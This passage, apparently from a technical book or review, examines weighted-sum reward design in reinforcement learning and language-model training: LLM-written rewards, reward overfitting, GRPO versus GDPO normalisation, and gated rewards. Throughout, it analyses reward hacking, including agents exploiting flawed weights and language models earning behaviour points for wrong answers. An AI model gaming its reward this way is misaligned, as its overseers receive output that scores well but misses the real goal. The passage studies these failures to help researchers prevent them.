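Feedback between rounds helps on some tasks. The researchers divided 16 rewards into rounds in different ways, from a single round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, the division made little difference. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, but on another hard task, pushing an object, more rounds seemed to give slightly worse results.

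### Similar factors, different weights

The Gran Turismo work gives more direct evidence that the candidate rewards differ in their weights. Ma and colleagues asked a language model for rewards that would make an agent win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten weighted sums, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. Another model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person then commented on the winner. One search therefore needed 20 shortened training runs, which would take about 40 days if run one after another, before the final full-length runs.

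They repeated the search ten times. Every final agent stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When the model wrote only one reward per round, eight of ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy.

To find out how much the generated rewards differed, Ma and colleagues took one whose agent had beaten GT Sophy and adjusted the weights in each of the others to match it as closely as possible on a varied set of recorded drives. The average correlation after this adjustment was nearly 1.0, so the language model had written much the same factors each time, and the rewards differed mainly in their weights. But the agents trained on the original versions performed very differently. Ma and colleagues suggest that better tuning of the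 weights could make the results more consistent.

They did not train agents on the adjusted rewards, so this remains a guess, and a correlation near 1.0 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a collision penalty applies in one of every thousand recorded moments. Unless the penalty is very large, leaving it out would hardly change the correlation, but it might determine whether the agent rams other cars. Adjusting several weights at once also makes a close match easier to achieve.

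A generated reward's similarity to a human-designed one also says little about how well its agent will perform. In Gran Turismo, the correlation between similarity to GT Sophy's reward and the agent's finishing position was only −0.177. BIRD measured how far generated rewards were from the ones supplied with each task and found almost no relation to the agents' scores. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. A search that tried to imitate a known reward would therefore not save much training.

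In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a language model's weights are inconsistent from one round to the next, and they try to improve the weights directly. Their system combines the model's assessment of each factor with the correlation between that factor and task performance during training, then smooths the result over several rounds. It beat the strongest baselines by 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks, but it also changed how factors are stored and reused, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. Correlation is also a rough measure of what a factor contributes. For example, if a collision penalty quickly teaches the agent to stop colliding, the penalty will barely vary after that and may get little credit for the improvement.

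### Training runs and the task metric

Automated searches need far fewer runs than the full grid of 823,543 settings, but they still train many agents.

| Search | Agents trained per search | How the search ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Faust and colleagues | Up to 1,000 | Distance travelled, height reached, or the standard return |
| *Eureka* | 80, usually repeated five times | Task metric |
| BIRD, most methods | 40 | Task success or the supplied reward; for one method, a model that watches video |
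| Ma and colleagues | 20 shortened runs | A model that compares video and driving data |

Someone tuning by hand might well train fewer than 40 agents, but automation saves the designer the work of watching every agent and deciding what to change. Automation makes most sense when simulation takes little time and compute, and least when a single run takes ten days or the agent has to learn on a real robot.

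The search also needs a measure to tell good agents from bad ones, and it will exploit any mistake in that measure. Faust and colleagues saw this on the task of standing up, where neither of two measures produced a humanoid that stood. When their program optimised the standard return, the humanoid learned to jump and fall in a loop. When it optimised height, the humanoid rose steadily, but only to just above a kneeling position.

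BIRD checked this more systematically by having two of its researchers rate 257 clips of trained agents for task completion and, for most clips, how natural the movement looked. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark score for the robot arm (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well for the tasks with patients (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). Some of the disagreement may be due to rater error, because contact force and speed are hard to judge from video.

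Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot, and these earned a similar reward. The fault was therefore in the reward that came with the task, not in the training. In another example, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

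If a model that watches the agents replaces the metric, the search depends on that model's judgement. In Gran Turismo, the model agreed with human experts on 74% of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). But when a language model also replaced the person who commented on the winners, only three of ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track. In BIRD, the video judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor agents, but its average error almost doubled on the best agents, which a search most needs to tell apart.

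One safeguard is to fix the test of success before the search begins. *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model adjust the relative weights of a robot's reward, along with limits on how far the robot may depart from behaviour it has already learned. The model cannot change the definition of the task or the separate check of whether the robot succeeded, so it cannot raise the success rate by making the task easier. Training also stops early if the success rate falls too far below its best level. However, the check covers only what its designers included. For opening a drawer, it tests how far the drawer has moved, so a robot that damages the handle by yanking it could still pass.

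## Why do tuned weights fail in new conditions?

A designer who tunes weights by training agents learns only that the chosen weights work in those training conditions. Another reward might have done slightly worse there but much better elsewhere. Booth and colleagues call this problem *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data well but predicts new data badly.

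Their definition uses *learning contexts*, each of which combines an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained on the reward r in the contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is a wider range of contexts. An overfit reward may still make the right policy optimal. The trouble is that agents reliably find that policy only with the algorithm and settings the designer used for tuning. This also biases research, because a comparison of two algorithms on the same reward favours the one that the reward was tuned for.

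### Thousands of rewards in one small world

Booth and colleagues measured overfitting in Hungry Thirsty. They took nine possible values for each of the four numbers in the reward and removed combinations that obviously reward standing at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward they trained ten agents with Q-learning, then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. To compare algorithms, they took 107 rewards written by participants in their user study and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network methods (PPO, DDQN and A2C).

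They then ranked the rewards in each context by the total number of moves the agents spent not hungry during training, and compared the rankings. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| What differed between the two contexts | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
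| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that the better of two rewards in one context is also the better one in another about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The largest gap between algorithms was for the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Out of a possible million moves, agents spent 232,055 not hungry with DDQN and 107 with A2C, or about one move in every 47 episodes. This reward gives 0.2 per move to an agent that is hungry but not thirsty, so the A2C agents may have settled for staying at the water. Because Booth and colleagues had picked the most extreme case, they ran it another 30 times. The gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

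Some of the disagreement in the table has other causes. With ten runs per reward, each ranking depends a good deal on chance, which pushes the correlations towards zero. A different discount factor can also change which policy is best under a reward, so some rewards may have ranked lower because they now defined a different task. But changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't change which policy is best, and those correlations were about as low.

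The rewards that did best in one context were rarely the best in another. Among the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C had the same best reward, which was 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward for Q-learning was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the same reward on a different scale.

### Overfitting by practitioners

To see whether people overfit too, Booth and colleagues took every reward the participants had tried and trained new agents on each one with DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward they had discarded beat the one they submitted by a wide margin with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

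This measure is looser than the formal definition because it would count a submitted reward as overfit if it lost clearly with one of the three algorithms, even if it was best on average. The margin for a clear loss was 20,000 moves over 5,000 episodes, or an average of 4 moves out of 200 per episode.

All of this evidence comes from one gridworld. The four numbers in its reward are a simple kind of weight, because exactly one of the four combinations of hunger and thirst holds at any moment, so only one weight applies at a time. The study therefore cannot show how common overfitting is when a reward adds together terms for speed, energy and comfort.

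Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) studied larger tasks in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. In Lunar Lander, they paired one reward weight with one learning setting at a time and tried 100 values of each, with ten training runs per combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the learning settings. The best weights on velocity depended on them less. The best weight on tilting hardly depended on them, probably because the tilting weight mattered little anyway. In some cases the range of workable weights ended abruptly, so a small change in a learning setting could make good weights useless.

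One suggestion is to tune the weights and the learning settings together. For a simulated humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm, the default values gave a score of 3,273. Tuning only the learning settings raised it to 4,881, tuning only the weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. Joint tuning also helped a robot arm that wipes a table, but it brought little or no gain on two easier tasks. This method finds weights and settings that suit each other, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights will work with anything else.

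### When a factor's scale changes

A factor's effective weight depends on how much the factor varies, so it can change while the stated weight stays the same. Suppose a robot's reward has two uncorrelated terms, for speed and energy use, and each accounts for half of the variance in the total. The robot then moves from flat ground to hills, where the standard deviation of its energy use doubles and that of its speed stays the same. The variance of the energy term quadruples, so energy now accounts for 80% of the total variance.

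A walking robot uses more energy in the hills than on flat ground, so the energy penalty in its reward grows there. Whether this is a fault depends on how the designer chose the penalty's weight. If the designer set it to the price of electricity, the penalty should grow, because the extra electricity costs more. But if the designer raised it until the robot walked well on flat ground, there is no reason to expect it to suit the hills, and the robot may now get the most reward by standing still.

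The number of times an agent can collect a reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles. Its reward combined a bonus for success, a penalty for distance from the target and, in some versions, a penalty for effort. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, and it received the bonus once per correct press. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect success.

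In another task, the fingertip has to follow a moving ball, and the arm gets the bonus at every time step the fingertip is inside the ball. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the tracking worse. Selder and colleagues suspect this happened because the bonuses add up over the episode. When they applied their guidelines to two new tasks, they chose a bonus weight of 30 for typing, where earning the bonus ends the episode, and 1 for steering a toy car, where the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly.

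Changing the size of the problem can also make a reward fail, as happened with the Hungry Thirsty rewards when the food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues see such failures as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than a complete statement of it. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts a search algorithm as it tries to turn all the digits in a string of n bits to 1. The original reward led to reasonable policies at n = 50, but the gap to a strong known policy widened as n grew, and from n = 200 the agent never came close to that policy during training. Longer strings may also be harder to learn from under any reward, so the reward's scale may not fully explain the gap.

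### When training runs longer

Designers may tune weights on short runs to save computing time and then train the final agent for longer. This selects weights that give good behaviour early in training, when the agent may not yet have found the behaviour that earns the most reward.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained an agent to play the Atari game River Raid. The true reward was for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while moving smoothly, but the training reward penalized jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, so a designer who compared weights during that period would have seen nothing wrong. With more training, the training reward kept rising at the expense of the true reward.

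Long training can also make an agent lose a good policy without finding one that earns a higher reward. With n = 100, the bit-string agent found a good policy early, then drifted away from it and did not recover.

These two failures need different remedies. A designer can recover a lost policy by keeping the version of the agent with the highest return, which was one of the few choices that clearly helped in the BIRD benchmark. In River Raid the same rule would make things worse, because the return was still rising while the true reward fell, so the designer has to pick the version by the task metric instead.

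There is also no standard run length that would be long enough to reveal the problem. In language models, for instance, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the onset of reward hacking varied widely between the flaws it tested, and *SimHack* (2026) found that it varied between training recipes even with the same starting model.

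### When the optimiser gets stronger

A wrong ratio between two weights may do no harm until an agent is skilled enough to exploit it. Suppose a car earns 10 points for a trip in its own lane. If it weaves through traffic instead, it makes five lane changes and earns g extra points for progress, where g depends on how skilfully it drives. The overseer thinks the reward should deduct 1 point for each lane change, but it deducts only 0.2.

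| Extra progress, g | Reward for staying in lane | Reward for weaving | Behaviour with the higher reward | Its value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | Staying in lane | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10.1 | Weaving | 6.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | Weaving | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | Weaving | 11 |

As g goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the best achievable reward rises by 0.1 while the value to the overseer falls by 3.9. Anyone who tracked only the reward would miss the change. The wrong weight is harmful while g is between 1 and 5. Above 5, weaving is worthwhile even under the overseer's weight, so the agent is right to weave.

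Pan and colleagues looked for such effects by training agents of different sizes, whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments. In four of the nine rewards, the factors were right but one weight was too low.

| Environment | Factor with too low a weight | True reward fell as models grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
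| Highway traffic | Acceleration | No | No |
| Highway traffic | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Health | No | No |
| River Raid | Smooth movement | No | No |

The other five rewards replaced a factor, left one out, added one or measured one in too small an area. Four of these lowered the true reward, three of them suddenly. One used the average speed of traffic instead of average commuting time. Small models let a car merge from a slip road onto the highway. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the highway go faster but meant the stopped car never finished its commute.

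So wrong weights did less damage than wrong factors in these tests, although the result depends on how wrong Pan and colleagues chose to make each weight. The two kinds of error also overlap, because leaving a factor out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Greater ability did not always hurt. In another version of River Raid, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger models survived so much longer that they also scored more points in the game.

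Later work confirms that a reasonable reward can fail under optimisation, but not that stronger optimisation must make it fail. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic and pandemic environments and to a third, insulin dosing. In each, they started with a *base policy*, such as a standard model of human driving. The flawed reward correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. When they trained an agent on the flawed reward alone, the correlation broke down, and the agent earned less true reward than the base policy.

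The researchers could prevent this by penalising the agent for moving too far from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. They found that agents trained with this penalty improved on the base policy by the true measure, and they proved a lower bound on the improvement. The bound allows a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger. The method needs a tolerable base policy, and the strength of the penalty is one more weight to choose. The traffic test again used average speed in place of commuting time, so it was not a second test of the result on lane changes.

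*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a related problem for systems that generate text or other outputs. It writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is and s is a spurious part. Training multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), and a smaller λ means more aggressive optimisation. Suppose s gives a bad output a total reward 0.1 higher than a good one. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the bad output against the good one by 1.1. With λ = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

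However, the agent still has to discover the flaw. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a flawed reward without first seeing examples of the exploit.

### When exact weights matter little

The experiments with the simulated arm are also the best evidence against the view that rewards need precise weights. Selder and colleagues trained over 500 policies and concluded that a fairly wide range of weights works. In the button task without an effort penalty, changing the weight on distance made hardly any difference. The weights they list run from 0.1 to 10, which is two orders of magnitude rather than the three they report.

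Adding a penalty for effort made the weights matter more. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on the formula for effort. With effort weights above 10, the arm could press at most one button under three of the four formulas. With two of the formulas, low weights on distance could also cause failure.

A simple inequality accounts for most of this. Compared with letting the arm hang still, pressing the button earns a bonus B and reduces the total distance penalty by D, but costs effort E. Pressing is better when

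w_bonus·B + w_distance·D > w_effort·E

Any positive weights work if there is no effort penalty, because the right side is then zero. But if effort is penalized with a large enough weight, hanging still is the arm's best behavior.

Even the bonus and the distance penalty can conflict. With a bonus weight of 0.25 or less, the arm typically went to the button but failed to press it. A correct press starts the next trial, usually with a new target further away, so a small bonus may not have made up for the extra distance penalty.

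Dawes found a similar tolerance in statistical prediction. In one of the data sets, judges used ten facts about psychology students to predict their first-year grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas with random weights, but with the right sign on each factor, averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights reached 0.69. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions.

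Random or equal weights work this well only if the analyst first puts the factors on a common scale, and if the factors are not negatively correlated with each other. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the general formula is

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y |
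|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

When the factors conflict strongly enough, swapping the two weights can nearly reverse the ranking. Training tends to create this conflict. A poorly trained robot can often become both faster and safer, but a robot on the Pareto front can gain speed only by giving up safety. With two factors, the outcomes along the front are always negatively correlated.

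The options in Dawes's examples were also fixed in advance. The students' test scores were already on file, and no choice of weights could change them. In another example, the people choosing a new bullet for the Denver police could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the harm it might do. Analysts gave the criteria equal weights and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on both. Only eight of the available bullets were on the Pareto front, and Dawes notes that any weighting would have picked one of them. A trained agent may have thousands of policies on its front, and the weights determine which of them it learns.

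Two rewards can correlate almost perfectly on recorded behaviour and still produce different agents. Ma and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the Gran Turismo study. They took the final rewards from two searches that had produced poor agents, adjusted the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with one that had produced a good agent, and trained new agents on them. They report that a gap in performance could still remain.

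## What happens when language models are trained on summed rewards?

A language model in training usually writes a whole answer before it receives any reward. Programs or other models then score the answer on factors such as correctness, adherence to the required format, length, readability, and the number of searches or other tool calls. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, as in robotics. But a widely used family of training methods rescales this sum before using it to update the model, which changes the effect of each weight.

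### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. It then turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean replaces the separate model that older methods need to estimate how much reward to expect.

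Suppose a model writes four answers, and the reward has a weight of 5 on format, 1 on correctness and 0.5 on a style score out of 10.

| Answer | Format | Correct | Style | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1.16 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | −0.39 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.39 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | −1.16 |

Format has the largest weight, but changing that weight would not change the advantages, because every answer gets the same 5 points for format and subtracting the mean removes them. Style accounts for 80% of the variance in the reward and correctness for 20%, although correctness has twice the weight. As a result, training makes the wrong answer C more likely and the correct answer B less likely.

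These shares change from prompt to prompt. If all four answers are wrong, correctness also contributes nothing, and style alone determines the update. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the update full-sized, however small the differences in style. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), a single reward with a large scale accounts for 91% of the variance of the sum.

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that a format reward can quickly reach its maximum, dominate the total and dilute the other rewards. The format reward may well dominate the total, but it has no influence in a group where every answer earns it, so it can dilute the other rewards only in groups where some answers still break the format.

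### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising before adding. (The lead author is not the Liu of *MLREF*.) For each factor k, their method computes

Aₖ = (zₖ − mean of zₖ in the group) / standard deviation of zₖ in the group

and then adds up w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ. A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of factors. If a factor is the same for every answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) defines the result as zero. So a factor that every answer satisfies still teaches nothing.

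Liu and colleagues start with two answers scored on two yes-or-no factors. If the first answer satisfies neither factor and the second satisfies one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer satisfies both factors. In that case, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, so the model learns more from the larger difference.

They also describe three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one factor and (0, 0, 1) on the other. GRPO gives no signal because the totals are equal. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but with equal weights its advantages are also zero, because the two normalised lists are opposites and cancel out.

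GDPO makes the factors vary equally within a group, but this doesn't necessarily make each one count as much as the overseer intends. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and each answer earns one point for being correct and one for staying within a length limit. Half the answers are correct, and one of these is the only answer that is too long.

| Answers | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
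|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and short | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 8 wrong and short | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| 1 correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO penalises a wrong answer and an overlong one equally, as the stated weights specify. GDPO penalises the overlong answer almost four times as much only because overlong answers are rare in this group.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GDPO does not remove the correlation between factors. Effective weights can therefore still differ from the stated ones, as in the example of the dean's staff scores.

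### The GDPO experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of its answers in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the larger model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

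The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so in this comparison GDPO gives format more relative influence than GRPO does, as well as normalising differently. GRPO with a larger weight on format might have closed some of the gap. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO left accuracy at 29.3% but produced no correctly formatted answers. The difference in range cannot fully explain that failure, because ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance and still learned the format.

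In the maths experiments, the rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) both ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Overlong answers before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
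| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and answer length, but all the models lost accuracy on AIME in exchange for shorter answers. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one. One would expect this pattern from a method that penalises rare violations heavily. In coding tests with a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rates were fairly close to GRPO's, and it produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

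The researchers then lowered the weight on length for the 7B model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. They argue that writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a harder problem, so the model learns it first whatever the weights. In the training run they plot, which is for the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell.

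### Raising the weights of lagging factors

If some rewards reach their maximum early, a program could move weight to the others during training. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a 14-billion-parameter model that compares two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. The four rewards cover the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether the discussion was worth having, and the format. The format reward reached its maximum after about 50 steps, while the others were still improving.

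Their method, AdaReward, gives each factor a target ρ and measures the gap δ between the target and the current average reward. Every five steps it computes

w̃ = w(1 + αδ)

where α is 0.5 for a factor below its target and 0.1 for one above it. It keeps w̃ within fixed bounds and sets the new weight to 0.3w + 0.7w̃. Suppose the verdict reward averages 0.65, with a target of 0.95 and a starting weight of 5. Then w̃ is 5.75 and the new weight is 5.53, an increase of about 10%.

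The weights hardly fall when a score exceeds its target. The target for format is 0.99 and the highest possible score is 1, so an update can reduce the weight on format by at most 0.07%. A factor below its target gains weight at every update, and one that stays well below it ends up close to its upper bound. With a constant gap of 0.3, the weight on the verdict would rise to about 9.7 after seven updates, or 35 steps, and then level off just below its bound of 10. From then on, the weight would depend mainly on the bound the designer chose.

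The table gives accuracy on two tests of AI judges. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.5% and 83.8%.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Adaptive weights improved results by 1.6 to 2.6 points across both training methods. But if the verdict's weight stayed near 10 for most of training, a fixed weight of 10 might have worked as well. The comparison can't rule this out because it included only one fixed setting.

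Qian and colleagues say the method works without manual tuning, but someone still has to choose four starting weights, four targets, two values of α, two pairs of bounds, the smoothing constant and the interval between updates. That is 16 numbers, compared with three free ratios for a fixed sum of four factors. They also set the scores inside each factor by hand. For example, a wrong verdict gets 0.7 if most of the imaginary judges were right in the last round before it. Some of these numbers may be easier to choose than weights, since a target of 0.95 has an obvious meaning. But the rule gives more weight to whichever factor is furthest from its target, and that factor may be harder to improve rather than more important to the overseer.

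### More weight, lower score

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* directly tests whether changing the reward weights changes a language model's output. Its models turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combines scores for syntax (16 rules of the diagram notation), readability (15 measures of complexity) and similarity to a reference diagram. The training method, which is related to GRPO, compares four diagrams for each description. The researchers compared equal weights with weights of 60% on one factor and 20% on each of the other two. The table shows the score on the favoured factor for models first trained on example diagrams.

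| Factor with 60% of the weight | Llama 3.1 8B: equal weights | 60% | Qwen 2.5 14B: equal weights | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Similarity to reference | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

With Llama, every factor scored lower when it had more weight. Qwen could be steered towards readability, but its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

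The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a 60% weight makes the comparison within a group depend mostly on one factor, so the signal becomes noisy if the four diagrams hardly differ on that factor. The other is that all three scores describe the same diagram, so optimizing for one can disrupt the structure that all three depend on.

The first explanation fits poorly with how the advantages work. If four diagrams have nearly the same syntax score, syntax has little influence even at 60% weight, and the other two factors determine the comparison. The scores are also fixed calculations, so a small difference in syntax is not measurement error. The second explanation fits Llama better, since its other scores fell too, but it does not explain why training on a reward that favours syntax would converge on bad syntax.

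The reward with 60% of its weight on syntax gives higher scores to the better diagrams. Under this reward, valid diagrams from the collapsed Llama model average 0.684, while those from the model trained with equal weights would average 0.861. The collapsed model also produced more invalid diagrams, each of which received a one-point penalty. So the 60% weight did not make bad syntax score better, and training failed to find the behaviour that would have scored higher.

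Another run suggests that the weighting was not the only cause. When Llama was trained with equal weights and without the example diagrams, its syntax score collapsed to 0.664, and its other two scores were also within 0.005 of those from the syntax-weighted run. Both runs seem to have produced much the same faulty behavior. Putting 60% of the weight on similarity, again without the example diagrams, gave a higher syntax score than equal weights did, at 0.867.

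Chance may also have played a part. The researchers programmed the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical ways, and the resulting Llama models differed by 0.059 on syntax. The collapse was more than four times as large, so variation of that size cannot explain it. But the significance tests compare trained models across 105 descriptions, so they cannot show how often retraining with the same weights would lead to a collapse. The experiment also tested only one degree of emphasis, and the researchers note that a milder one might work.

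### Paying for good behaviour in wrong answers

The rewards in the diagram study were hard to exploit by ignoring one factor completely. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward that was easier to exploit. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text, with the reward

r = F1 + w₁·grounding − w₂·cost − w₃·redundancy − w₄·invalid calls

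F1 measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much the answer draws on the text the model retrieved. The other terms penalise searching too much, repeating searches and writing tool calls that don't work.

At step 500, the model answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%, but only 19.9% of answers were exactly right. The run collapsed around step 1,302, when outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

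According to Verma, the model earned behaviour points even when its answers were wrong. An answer that stayed close to the retrieved text after one tidy search scored well on everything except F1, and this was easier than finding the right answer. GRPO-style comparisons add to the problem because, when every answer in a group has an F1 of zero, only the behaviour terms determine which answers the model learns to imitate.

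Changing the weights alters the terms of this trade. Let w be the weight on behaviour, and suppose a new habit improves the behaviour score by Δb and lowers F1 by Δc. The habit increases the reward whenever

w·Δb > Δc

A behaviour gain of 0.2 makes up for an F1 loss of up to 0.10 when w = 0.5, but only up to 0.02 when w = 0.1. The designer can therefore rule out trades that lose a lot of F1 by lowering w, but any positive weight still allows trades that lose less.

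Verma's conclusion that changing the weights only moves the exploit elsewhere is slightly too strong, since a low weight is safe if every available habit loses more reward through F1 than it gains through the behaviour terms. But the designer can't list those habits in advance, and a very low weight gives the model little reason to search well. None of the ablations in the book systematically varies the weights of the sum. One replaced the adaptive gate described below with a constant, and it did worst of the four changes to the reward's structure. If the constant simply multiplied the behaviour terms, that run used a reweighted sum.

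### Paying only when the answer is correct

Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour terms by a *gate* that depends on F1:

r = F1 + g(F1) × behaviour, where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a correct answer. It makes correctness and behaviour interact, like the product term in the earlier example of correct and clear answers. Suppose good behaviour is worth 0.5 and bad behaviour −0.5.

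| Answer | Reward as a sum | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, good behaviour | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| Correct, bad behaviour | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, good behaviour | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad behaviour | −0.5 | 0 |

The summed reward gives a well-behaved wrong answer the same score as a badly behaved correct one. With the gate, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

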